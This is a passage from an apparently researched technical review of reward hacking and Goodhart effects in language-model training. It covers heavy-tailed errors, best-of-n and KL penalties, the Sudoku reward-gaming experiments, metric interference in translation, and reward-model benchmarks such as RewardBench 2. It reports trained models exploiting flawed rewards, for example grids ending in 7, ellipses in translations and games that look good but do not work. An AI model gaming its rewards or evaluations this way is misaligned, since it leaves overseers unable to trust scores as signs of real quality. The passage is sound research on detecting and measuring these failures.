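A high overall correlation gives little protection against power-law errors. According to a rough rule in the paper, selecting more strictly than the top 14% can be counterproductive even when the correlation is 0.99. In one simulation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang chose among 100,000 recommendation algorithms using a measure that underestimated how quickly users get hooked on what they see. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but the algorithm it ranked highest scored only 986 on the goal, while the best algorithm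 scored 56,539. Under the normal model, a measure with that correlation would have achieved 80% of the possible gain.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that heavy tails can make the KL penalty ineffective. The paper calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t.

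If a starting policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the starting policy arbitrarily close to zero. Raising the probability of scoring above some threshold t to c/t adds at least about c to the average score. As t grows, the KL divergence shrinks to zero, because such scores weren't extremely rare under the starting policy. If true quality is light-tailed, these policies are no better on average than the starting policy.

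This result holds even if the error depends on quality, but it shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase the score and the KL divergence together.

Their positive result needs stronger conditions. If error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's average quality grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks to zero.

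Best-of-n can't exploit heavy tails as easily, because it makes no output more than n times as likely as before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the reward under best-of-n grows at most like a power of log n. This rules out the runaway scores in the construction above, but true quality can still fall back to average, as happens under Student's t.

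### When the error depends on quality

The guarantees for light-tailed errors fail if some outputs have noisier scores than others. Gui and colleagues consider normal errors whose standard deviation depends on true quality. As n grows, best-of-n converges on outputs at the quality level with the noisiest scores, because a wider spread eventually matters more for reaching an extreme score than any fixed advantage in quality. Best-of-n therefore ends up choosing the worst outputs if their scores are the noisiest.

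El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even more extreme case, in which the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but has a heavier tail for worse outputs. As selection gets stricter, the average true quality of the selected outputs falls without limit. A developer who checked only the average and variance of the errors would not detect the problem.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normal scores to 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model, while its scores for random token sequences were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one they found 1% of the time would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible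 sequences, and it measured the tail of the scores, from which we can only infer the tail of the errors.

If real reward models have light-tailed errors, something else must explain the falls that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the features that earn undeserved reward also tend to make an output worse. The errors would then depend on quality, and light tails would not rule out such falls.

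The difference between scores and errors also matters when setting the strength of selection automatically. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates how heavy the tail of the reward is for each prompt and selects more cautiously when it is heavy. But extreme scores may come from excellent outputs rather than errors in the reward, in which case caution is a mistake. In tests by Gui and colleagues, a simple measure of the spread of the top scores was no use for predicting where a limit on n would help, though they didn't test *Best-of-Tails* itself.

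### Which measure of error suits best-of-n

Huang and colleagues earlier measured a reward model's error by its average squared difference from true quality, and performance by average true quality. By these measures, best-of-n is not the best way to select among samples. Sriraman and Block argue that both measures are a poor fit. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not which outputs best-of-n picks. When people only compare outputs, there may be no meaningful numerical quality to average.

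They therefore use the pairwise error rate and the win rate instead. By these measures, best-of-n is optimal if n is well chosen, though too large an n can still make results worse. They also propose a variant that penalises outputs the starting policy rarely produces, and prove that its performance doesn't get worse as n grows. If answers are either right or wrong, win rate and average quality are equivalent. Huang and colleagues had already found best-of-n to be optimal in that case.

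Pairwise error on the starting policy's outputs is a reasonable measure for best-of-n, because best-of-n can only return outputs sampled from that policy. It is less informative about a policy that has learned to write things the starting policy almost never wrote.

### A reward that was right 99.3% of the time

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) show in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* how badly training can go with a reward that looks excellent in tests. They gave a small model the first part of a Sudoku grid and trained it to write the rest. The reward was a classifier's estimated probability that the finished grid was valid. The classifier was trained on 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid, but 500 of those labelled valid were actually invalid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid in the data did.

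The classifier was right on 99.3% of test grids, but it accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids ending in 7. During reinforcement learning, the share of the model's grids that ended in 7 rose to about 85%, compared with 0.1% of the correct answers. The average reward climbed above 0.8, but the share of valid grids never reached 15%. A model trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including 500 that were actually invalid, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

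The test couldn't have revealed the problem because the test grids came from the same data. Any that ended in 7 had the same wrong label, so the classifier's mistake counted as correct.

In a second experiment, all the labels were correct, but nearly every invalid grid had a repeat among its last nine numbers, so the classifier could reach 99.9% accuracy by checking little else. Early in training, most of the model's grids avoided such repeats. These grids earned an average reward above 0.98, but about 93% of them were invalid.

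Something similar happened with real data when Pang and colleagues trained a reward on expert annotations of errors in Chinese-to-English translations. The reward gave an ellipsis almost the maximum score wherever one appeared, and more than three quarters of the translation model's outputs contained one after training with this reward.

The researchers designed the Sudoku experiments to produce a failure and set the KL penalty to maximise the reward. A stronger penalty might have made the failure less severe. But the experiments show that a reward can be highly accurate on a test set and still be unsafe to optimise.

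### Misordered outputs and new outputs

A reward can fail because it misorders outputs that the policy already produces, or because training leads to outputs that no test contained.

Scorer A misorders outputs, and so does a reward model that gives some wrong answers extremely high scores. A developer can find such errors by asking people to judge the policy's highest-scoring outputs, and can fix them by making the scorer more accurate on those outputs.

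A reward that is accurate on the model's best current outputs may still misjudge new ones. Suppose one in ten million of a model's outputs contains some odd phrase. A test on 100,000 outputs would have a 99% chance of missing it. If the reward wrongly gives outputs with the phrase two points more than others, then by the exponential reweighting described earlier, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 uses the phrase in about 98% of its outputs. Best-of-n with n = 100 would use it in at most one in 100,000 outputs. New outputs are therefore mainly a danger in reinforcement learning, where a reward can look accurate on the top outputs before training and still be wrong about most of what the model writes afterwards.

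One remedy is to collect new judgements as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, the predicted gold reward is

d · (α − β·log d + β·log k)

The extra term, β·d·log k, offsets part of the loss that Gao and colleagues attribute to extremal Goodhart. It leaves α unchanged, so the noise in each reward model does as much harm as before. The calculation assumes that α and β are the same in every stage and that the distances covered in each stage sum to the total distance, and they didn't test it.

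A reward model's input can also be unfamiliar even when the output it scores is familiar. Gui and colleagues had a reward model score the same 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems in different formats. When it saw both question and answer, best-of-n peaked at n = 64 and showed no clear decline up to n = 256. When it saw only the answer, best-of-n peaked at n = 4, and correctness fell by six percentage points by n = 256. When the researchers hid the question but kept the usual conversational format, there was no clear decline. The missing question alone therefore doesn't explain the drop, and the unfamiliar format was probably part of the cause.

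## What happens when an evaluation metric is reused as a training target

Once developers train a model against a metric, a higher score no longer shows that the model has improved. Whether people find the outputs better depends on which metric was used. Researchers have compared metric scores with human ratings after training on several tasks.

### Summaries trained on ROUGE

Böhm and colleagues found that most of the summaries with the highest ROUGE scores weren't good, though a developer who uses ROUGE as a reward assumes that they are. The table shows their figures for each scorer's precision (the share of its picks that were good) and recall (the share of good summaries that it picked), alongside its correlation with human ratings.

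| Scorer | Rank correlation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 39% | 43% |
| InferSent similarity | 0.33 | 42% | 46% |
| Learned reward without BERT | 0.31 | 49% | 53% |
| Learned reward with BERT | 0.51 | 56% | 61% |

Of the twelve existing metrics, InferSent similarity had the highest correlation with human judgments. It compares numerical representations of a summary and a human-written one. One of the learned rewards had about the same correlation but picked good summaries more often, so two scoring methods can match human judgments about equally well overall and still differ in how well they find good outputs.

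The team then trained summarisers on the best learned reward, which used the language model BERT to represent the text. In the cleanest comparison, they trained the same summariser once on ROUGE and once on the learned reward, and the only other difference was a length limit. Training on ROUGE produced higher ROUGE scores, but readers gave the learned-reward version an average rating of 2.20 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 1.75 for the ROUGE version. They rated the learned-reward version higher on 75% of the 20 articles and the ROUGE version higher on 15%.

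A second test compared three systems that copy whole sentences from an article. ROUGE ranked them in the opposite order to five human readers. The system with the highest ROUGE-1 score, 41.5, had the lowest human rating, 1.66. It wrote the longest summaries, and longer summaries tend to score higher on ROUGE at these lengths. It also sometimes included the same sentence twice, which readers disliked. The system trained on the learned reward scored 39.6 on ROUGE-1, and readers rated it 2.52. However, the three systems also used different training methods, and the one with the learned reward received a bonus for choosing an article's opening sentences.

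The BERT reward beat ROUGE on correlation, precision and recall, so the training results don't show which of these measures best predicts whether a metric will make a good reward.

### Rewards for writing questions

Two studies of programs that write questions about a passage reached different conclusions about automatic rewards. Hosking and Riedel (2019), in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, combined two plausible scores. One measured fluency by the probability a language model assigned to the question's wording. The other measured how well a question-answering system found the intended answer.

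Both scores improved with training, but human ratings fell. On a scale from 1 to 5, fluency dropped from 3.34 to 3.05 and relevance from 3.12 to 2.75. When Hosking and Riedel trained only on the question-answering score, one output was "who in anglicans ?", which leads the answering system to the right part of the passage but is barely a question. Adding a classifier to distinguish generated questions from real ones didn't restore the ratings.

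Across all the rated questions, the answering score correlated with human relevance ratings at 0.44, and the language model's score correlated with fluency ratings at 0.36. The scores identified the worst questions well but did not clearly separate the better ones, which fits the distinction that Böhm and colleagues drew in the same year. But some unintelligible questions also received high scores, so poor ranking of the good questions was only part of the problem.

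Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, found a reward that did help. They trained a model to write questions using three rewards, separately and together. The fluency reward again came from a language model, and the answerability reward was a question-answering model's confidence in its answer. The relevance reward came from a classifier trained to distinguish real questions from mismatched or altered ones, such as questions with one name replaced by another. People then rated questions about 200 documents.

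| Reward | Fluency (1–5) | Relevance (1–3) | Answerable | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 2.77 | 67% | 13.46 |
| Fluency | 4.07 | 2.78 | 61% | 15.22 |
| Relevance | 4.24 | 2.83 | 70% | 14.83 |
| Answerability | 3.82 | 2.63 | 46% | 13.95 |
| All three | 4.10 | 2.72 | 53% | 15.41 |

Rewarding answerability made the questions less answerable. The share of "what year" questions rose from 11% before this training to 45% after it, probably because the answering model had learned that such questions usually have an answer. BLEU rose under every reward and was highest for the model trained on all three rewards, although people could answer only about half of that model's questions.

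The relevance reward agreed best with human ratings and was the only reward that improved all three ratings. Xie and colleagues therefore advise developers to check a reward's correlation with human judgement before training. This is evidence against the strong form of the claim, because agreement across questions of all quality levels was enough to identify the best reward.

However, this evidence covers only three rewards, and the relevance reward may also have been the best at separating the top questions. Four of the five models that wrote the rated questions had already trained on these rewards, so the answerability reward's poor agreement may be partly a result of training. If so, testing the reward before training would have given less warning.

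In both studies, people gave lower ratings after training that used another model's ability to answer the questions as a reward. The classifiers had different effects, perhaps because they learned different things. Hosking and Riedel's classifier could use any sign that text was machine-written, while Xie and colleagues' classifier had to detect specific faults, such as a name that doesn't appear in the passage.

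### How a metric loses its independence

Even if training on a metric improves quality, the metric may exaggerate the improvement. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this problem metric interference. It occurs when developers use the same metric, or related ones, to both improve and evaluate a system.

They first studied the use of metrics to select training data. They trained a small language model on 80,000 translations from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by their scores on CometKiwi, XCOMET or MetricX. All three metrics are trained on human ratings. For English to Chinese, each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on the data it had selected. Most metrics also scored these models above the one trained on random data, so filtering probably helped, but the scores could not show which filter was best.

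The other three translation directions show much less interference. There, the model trained on CometKiwi's selection came first on almost every metric. XCOMET scored it above the model trained on XCOMET's own selection in all three directions.

Interference was stronger when a metric was used to choose the final translation. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a model generates several candidates, the metric scores each one using the others as references, and the candidate with the highest average score is selected. With 20 candidates per text, selecting by COMET raised the English-to-Chinese COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4. A gain of this size would normally mean a more than 90% chance that people prefer the new system. But BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2, and BLEURT, another metric trained on human ratings, fell slightly.

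A lower BLEU score doesn't prove that the translations got worse, since BLEU penalises unusual but valid wording. For comparison, Pombal and colleagues improved translations without using a metric, by replacing the 7-billion-parameter translation model with a 70-billion-parameter one. COMET and chrF, which counts shared character sequences, moved in the same direction on more than 70% of texts. When they used COMET to choose the translations, the two metrics moved in the same direction on about 63% of texts, and on about a third COMET scored the new translation higher but chrF did not. Even where chrF didn't change, COMET rose by almost two points on average.

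Choosing by BLEURT also inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, though by less. COMET was not used in the selection, but its scores correlate with BLEURT's at 0.75. Pombal and colleagues found a similar distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings from WMT 2024.

One entry in that competition, Tower-v2, used COMET to choose its translations. It came first for all 11 language pairs in the automatic ranking but not in the human one. The automatic ranking relied on MetricX and a version of CometKiwi, so the organisers had avoided the metric Tower-v2 used for selection.

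LLM judges have the same problem. In Chinese-to-English translation, using the judge Prometheus 2 to choose translations raised the average score it gave them from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered their COMET and chrF scores.

### Metrics that need no reference

Unlike BLEU or COMET, a reference-free metric needs only the source and the translation, so a developer can optimise it directly on the texts used for evaluation. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) showed that this is easy to do with COMET-QE, the reference-free version of COMET. The best COMET-QE score for German to English in a 2019 competition was 0.347. Using COMET-QE to choose among a standard model's candidate translations gave a score of 0.478.

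Optimised outputs often scored only average or worse on metrics that use a reference, and some contained obvious mistakes. The metric Prism-src scores a translation by its probability under a translation model. When Deutsch and colleagues optimised translations for it, a German sentence about a man with a bad hangover became one about a man with "one powerful cat", because the German word for "hangover" can also mean "cat". The wrong translation scored higher (−0.4) than the human one (−1.6).

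Deutsch and colleagues argue that such a metric measures how closely a system's outputs resemble the outputs the metric scores highest. They measured this resemblance with BERTScore, and its average correlation with the metric's scores was 0.95 for Prism-src and 0.92 for COMET-QE. The correlation alone doesn't prove a bias, because good translations also tend to resemble each other. But Prism-src also scored human translations below those of many systems, which is hard to explain by differences in quality. COMET-QE did this less, probably because it was trained on human ratings.

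They recommend using reference-free metrics to diagnose problems rather than to measure progress. But people didn't rate the optimised outputs, so the reference-based metrics may have scored some of them too low. The alternative, collecting human-written references, has also become less common. In WMT's 2026 metrics task, the references are machine translations, either edited by people or selected automatically. A metric that relies on them may favour systems whose translations resemble the original machine output.

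### One score for training and for the benchmark

*CogEvol* (2026) describes models that create slides and interactive web pages for lessons. The reward for interactive pages is also the scorer for the developers' own benchmark of 500 pages.

The first version of the reward judged only still images of each page. When the developers trained a 27-billion-parameter model on it, many of the model's games looked good but didn't work. The model's score for games on the original benchmark fell by 9.7 points out of 100. The developers then added a program that operates each page's controls in a browser and gives zero to pages that don't respond. By this measure, the score had fallen by 36 points, to 18.8. The original benchmark missed most of the decline because, like the reward, it didn't test whether the games worked.

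To check that the reward was the cause, the team trained a 4-billion-parameter model twice from the same starting point on the same data. Its score for games fell by 12.1 points with the old reward and rose by 5.8 with the new one.

The judge also gave nearly every page a high score, which left little difference between pages for training to learn from. Before reinforcement learning, pages from the larger base model averaged 4.88 out of 5 for scientific correctness, and 91% received full marks. The developers rewrote the judge's prompts to describe what each grade should look like, and compared versions by how they spread the scores on a separate set of pages. The average fell to 3.54, and only 3% of pages received full marks.

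A wider spread could be noise, so the team also compared the scores with human ratings of 128 pages. The new prompts raised the visual and content judges' rank correlation with those ratings from 0.67 to 0.74, and the complete reward's from 0.71 to 0.75.

These figures probably overstate how well the reward guides training. The 128 pages covered eight prompts and two models of very different ability, whereas during training the reward must rank eight pages that one model wrote for the same prompt. The developers also used agreement with human ratings to choose among candidate prompts, which tends to make the final figure higher than it would be on new pages.

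The reward gave zero to 18 pages with unresponsive controls, while people gave 13 of them some credit, mostly for their appearance. The developers kept the zeros because partial credit would encourage the model to produce more such pages. The disagreement was small, since the human ratings averaged 0.32 out of 5.

### Held-out metrics and human ratings

The usual precaution is to evaluate a system with a held-out metric, one that played no part in training or selection. A small model shows when this works. Suppose that the selection metric and the held-out metric each equal true quality plus an error, and that quality and both errors are normally distributed with variance 1. The errors are unrelated to quality, but have a correlation of c with each other. If selection raises the first metric by 2 points, true quality rises by 1 point, and the held-out metric rises by

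1 + c

If the errors are unrelated, the held-out metric measures the improvement correctly. If c = 0.5, the held-out metric shows a gain of 1.5 and would wrongly rank the system above a rival that used no metric in training and had a true gain of 1.2. Averaging ten held-out metrics doesn't help if each has the same c, because averaging reduces only the errors that the metrics don't share.

Pombal and colleagues tested how well held-out metrics compare Tower-v2 with its rivals on the WMT data. They used soft pairwise accuracy, which is 1 when a metric and human ratings support the same ranking with equal confidence. COMET, the metric that had chosen Tower-v2's translations, scored 0.828. The held-out metrics XCOMET and MetricX did no better, at 0.820 and 0.822. The simpler chrF has less in common with COMET but scored only 0.596, so a held-out metric has to be accurate as well as independent.

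Pombal and colleagues propose a remedy, MintAdjust, which learns to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations that no metric selected, and then replaces COMET's scores with these predictions. Overall accuracy stayed at 0.828, while accuracy against three strong language models rose from 0.678 to 0.685. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.866 overall, but simply averaging those metrics' rescaled scores gave 0.846. They compared these versions on the same test data, so the best result may be partly luck.

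Using several metrics works best when they have different weaknesses. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) used CometKiwi only to choose translations and evaluated the results with five other metrics. One of these, XCOMET, comes from the same developers as CometKiwi, but BLEU and chrF++ work quite differently. The study also collected human ratings for English-to-Japanese translations.

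Some weaknesses are common to many metrics. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) reports that 29% of a set of social media translations received high scores from XCOMET but low ratings from people. Some standard metrics scored severely flawed translations above error-free ones. Many severe errors came from translating slang or cultural references word for word, so another metric that favours literal translations would miss them too.

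An independent benchmark can also measure the wrong thing. *CogEvol* tested its models on EE-Eval, an outside benchmark that compares a page's interactive structure with an ideal design. The model trained on the faulty reward scored 57.96, slightly above the model trained on the corrected reward, which scored 57.50. A simple check for browser errors was more informative. It found problems on 11 of 127 pages for the first model and 4 for the second.

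Fresh human ratings avoid errors that automatic metrics share. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that its automatic scores might favour systems that use metrics to choose translations. The official ranking used professional annotators, according to Kocmi's *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025). For 2026, WMT planned to have people rate all systems except obvious outliers, instead of using automatic scores to drop the weaker ones. With an automatic cut, an inflated score could help one system reach the human evaluation at another's expense.

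Human ratings can also show which selection method to use. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that compares candidate translations with each other in a round-robin vote. Its choices agreed with human judgements much better than the choices of standard metric-based methods did.

Cost is the main limit on human evaluation and keeps many studies small. In *CogEvol*'s manual tests, 6 of 24 pages were unusable before the reward was corrected and 3 of 30 afterwards. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the prompts also differed. Reliably detecting a fall from 25% to 10% would take about 100 pages from each version. But the testers found faults that the automatic score didn't cover, including pages that mixed two languages, and these persisted after the correction.

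## How to test a learned proxy for the use it will have

The most direct way to test a reward is to train a model on it and ask people to judge the result. Few developers can do this for every candidate reward, so they rely on quicker tests, usually pairwise accuracy on a benchmark. A quicker test is useful only if it predicts how well the reward will work in its intended use, and some tests predict performance in one use much better than in another.

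### Similar accuracy, different results

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well pairwise accuracy predicts the outcome of optimisation. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, but reversed a different share of the labels for each one. Each reward model then took a turn as the gold reward while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. The researchers optimised Llama-3-8B-Instruct against each proxy and, with the same settings, against the gold reward itself. They then calculated

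share of gain = (gold reward after optimising the proxy − gold reward at the start) / (gold reward after optimising the gold reward − gold reward at the start)

The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and its share of the gain was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Accuracy was therefore informative, but proxies with about the same accuracy often produced quite different gains. The most accurate proxy often did not give the best result, especially under PPO.

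Under the normal model described earlier, accuracy would tell a developer everything. If the proxy and true quality have a correlation of r, then

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

An accuracy of 75% corresponds to r = 0.71, so best-of-n would achieve 71% of a perfect scorer's gain at every n and never get worse. Wen and colleagues found clear departures from this pattern. The gold score hardly fell as n grew when the gold reward was the model trained on unaltered labels, but it fell under nearly every proxy when the gold reward was a model trained with 15% of the labels reversed. Some of the proxies in the second case were about as accurate as those in the first, so their errors must have differed in ways that accuracy doesn't measure.

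These proxies differed only in how many of their training labels were wrong. Reward models from different developers also differ in their training data and in systematic faults, such as a bias toward long answers, so the correlations may not hold for them.

### Choosing the test pairs

How well accuracy predicts results also depends on which pairs a test contains. Wen and colleagues ranked several answers to each prompt by gold reward and built test sets from pairs at different ranks. Accuracy best predicted best-of-n results when the test paired middling answers with poor ones, and PPO results when it paired high-ranking answers with middling ones. The researchers suggest that PPO optimised the model harder, so it produced more high-ranking answers.

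This fits the argument that accuracy about good outputs matters more as optimisation grows stronger, and it is close to what Böhm and colleagues wanted from a reward. It gives less support to the strong form of the claim, because the most useful pairs still included a middling answer. However, pairs of excellent answers are hard to order, so noise may have made them less predictive.

Wen and colleagues conclude that a test doesn't need answers from the model that the developer will optimise. For PPO, Llama's own answers gave the highest correlation, 0.65, compared with 0.53 to 0.61 for answers from other sources. For best-of-n they gave the lowest, 0.64, compared with 0.68 to 0.75. Many of these differences are small relative to the uncertainty.

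The choice of prompts mattered more for PPO. As the researchers replaced more of the test prompts with paraphrases, accuracy predicted PPO results steadily less well, while the paraphrases affected predictions for best-of-n less. Using five answers per prompt instead of two improved predictions slightly, but when the researchers held the number of human comparisons fixed, the extra answers helped only with best-of-n.

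### Tests that ask for a winner

Best-of-n returns one output, so a natural test is whether the reward model can find the best output in a group. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RMB*, built such a test from real users' prompts and answers by 14 language models, which GPT-4 graded. Each item has one winner and at least two losers, and

best-of-n accuracy = share of items in which the winner outscores every loser

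Scores on this test averaged 17.5 percentage points below pairwise accuracy, but a harder test isn't necessarily a better predictor. We would expect the scoring rule to lower scores, because a reward model that orders 80% of pairs correctly, with independent errors, would rank a winner above two losers only 64% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues had reward models choose among five answers to prompts from outside benchmarks, then compared the results with the models' test scores. Best-of-n accuracy generally predicted the results better than pairwise accuracy did, and the original RewardBench predicted them poorly. Zhou and colleagues didn't check any of the tests against reinforcement learning, which they considered too slow and unstable.

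Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, collected 32 answers from a single model to each of 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, leaving out most prompts where nearly all the answers were right or nearly all were wrong. They then plotted how often the answer that a reward model scored highest out of n was correct, as n rose from 1 to 32. This curve shows whether selection gets worse at large n, which a single accuracy figure can't show. On MBPP Plus, a programming benchmark, the curves of many reward models turned downwards.

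### A good judge of chatbots that made a poor reward

Frick and colleagues also used each of nine reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model scored 16 of Llama's answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer, marked as preferred, with another answer picked at random from the ranking. They then trained Llama on these pairs with DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting models in 12,190 blind votes.

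The table lists the results beside two test scores from Frick, Li and colleagues' *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, both based on human votes on hard prompts. The first is accuracy on individual votes, and the second is the rank correlation between the reward model's ranking of 20 chatbots and the human ranking. The Arena score measures how often people prefer a model's answers. Llama scored 1178 before training.

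| Reward model | Accuracy on single votes | Rank correlation over 20 chatbots | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
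| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

In this table, the correlation with the Arena score is 0.71 for accuracy on single votes and −0.05 for the ranking of chatbots, so the ranking did not help predict the results of training.

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B is an example of the weak form of the claim. It ranked the 20 chatbots better than the other eight reward models did, but it had the lowest accuracy on single votes. The model trained with it scored 1173, no better than the untrained model, while the model trained with Athene-RM-70B scored 1216. Skywork's errors on individual answers averaged out when it ranked chatbots, but not when it chose among 16 answers to one prompt. Athene-RM-70B was good at both, so the two abilities don't always conflict.

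Nine reward models are too few for precise estimates. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the Arena scores, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The experiment also used DPO on a fixed set of answers from the starting model, so the reward models never scored outputs from a model that training had changed. In this respect the experiment resembles best-of-n more than PPO.

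### The weakest domain

A good average score can hide a serious weakness. In *RMB*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most helpful answer 70.5% of the time, the highest rate among 19 models, but it picked the most harmless answer only 51.8% of the time.

Frick and colleagues split their human votes into categories such as coding, mathematics and easy prompts. For nearly every measure they tried, a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the Arena results better than its average score did. For accuracy, the correlation peaked at 0.80 when they used a score near the bottom of each reward model's range across categories. They suggest that a model in training can exploit the reward model's weakness in any domain, even if the reward model scores well in others.

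If a reward model's weakest domain matters more than its average accuracy, a model with 70% accuracy in every domain may be safer than one with 80% in most domains and 55% in coding. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the improvement over using the average was small and all the measures used the same nine reward models, so their agreement adds little.

### One benchmark, two very different predictions

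*RewardBench 2* provides the clearest comparison between selection and training. It contains 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. About 70% of the prompts come from real users and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. In every domain except ties, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

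The Ties domain covers questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score depends on whether every correct answer outscores every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one is larger than the spread of scores among the correct answers. Suppose the correct answers score between 5 and 7 and the best wrong answer scores 2. The reward model passes both parts, because the gap of 3 exceeds the spread of 2. If the correct answers scored between 5 and 9, it would fail the second part, because the spread would be 4. The second part tests for the oversensitivity described earlier, which matters for training but not for best-of-n, where any correct answer will do.

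To test selection, the researchers had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, on seven standard benchmarks. The reward models' scores on *RewardBench 2* had a correlation of 0.87 with their results. The set-up favoured a high correlation because the reward models varied widely in quality and the language model was weak enough for the choice between them to matter. The researchers also tried stronger language models, but these gave so many correct answers that the choice made less difference. The benchmark will probably be less informative for a developer choosing between two good reward models for a strong language model.

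The researchers then trained the same language model with PPO against 17 reward models. The table groups the reward models by their relation to the language model. The last two columns are averages over different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared with each other. Before PPO, the language model scored 54.1 on the tasks in the last column.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
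|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately weak | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the deliberately weak reward models, which were trained on reversed preferences, but it did not help choose among the nine in the first row. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, while their PPO results differed by only 1.2 points. Within this group, the benchmark score correlated at 0.71 with the best-of-16 result and at −0.26 with the PPO result.

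The reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selection, yet PPO with them barely improved the language model. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct descend from the same base model, so even a difference in later training was enough to cause this failure. Reducing the KL penalty didn't close the gap. The same pattern appeared with the original RewardBench and other accuracy benchmarks, so it isn't specific to the researchers' own benchmark.

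### Why selection is easier to predict

The reward models built on Llama chose well among Tulu's answers, so they could rank what the language model wrote before PPO training. Their poor PPO results must come from something that selection doesn't test.

The poor results may come from reward variance, which affects PPO but not best-of-n, and which most of the benchmark doesn't account for. Another possible cause is that PPO led Tulu to write many outputs of kinds it had rarely written before, and the reward models misjudged them. *RewardBench 2* also reports that reward models slightly favour answers from their own base model's family. This might push the policy towards a style that doesn't suit it, but the paper doesn't test whether this explains the poor results.

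The differences within the first group may be small simply because the researchers tried several settings for each reward model and reported the best result reached at any point during training. A reward model that led to a sharp decline later would look as good as one that didn't. The results show that many reward models can guide a well-tuned PPO run that is stopped at the right time, but not which ones would be safe for longer training.

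The researchers advise developers who use PPO to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model, instead of using the finished reward model. This advice is sensible given their results, though the evidence about lineage comes from three reward models and one language model.

### An accuracy measure that forgives harmless errors

Another way to improve predictions is to count only the errors that are likely to affect training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proposes a measure that does not penalize a misranking if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average reward, since such errors are usually harmless.

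Suppose each test item has a preferred answer y⁺ and one or more rejected answers y⁻. Ordinary ranking accuracy counts an item as correct if y⁺ outscores every y⁻. Harm-aware accuracy is the share of items in which

highest r(x, y⁻) < max{ r(x, y⁺), V(x) }

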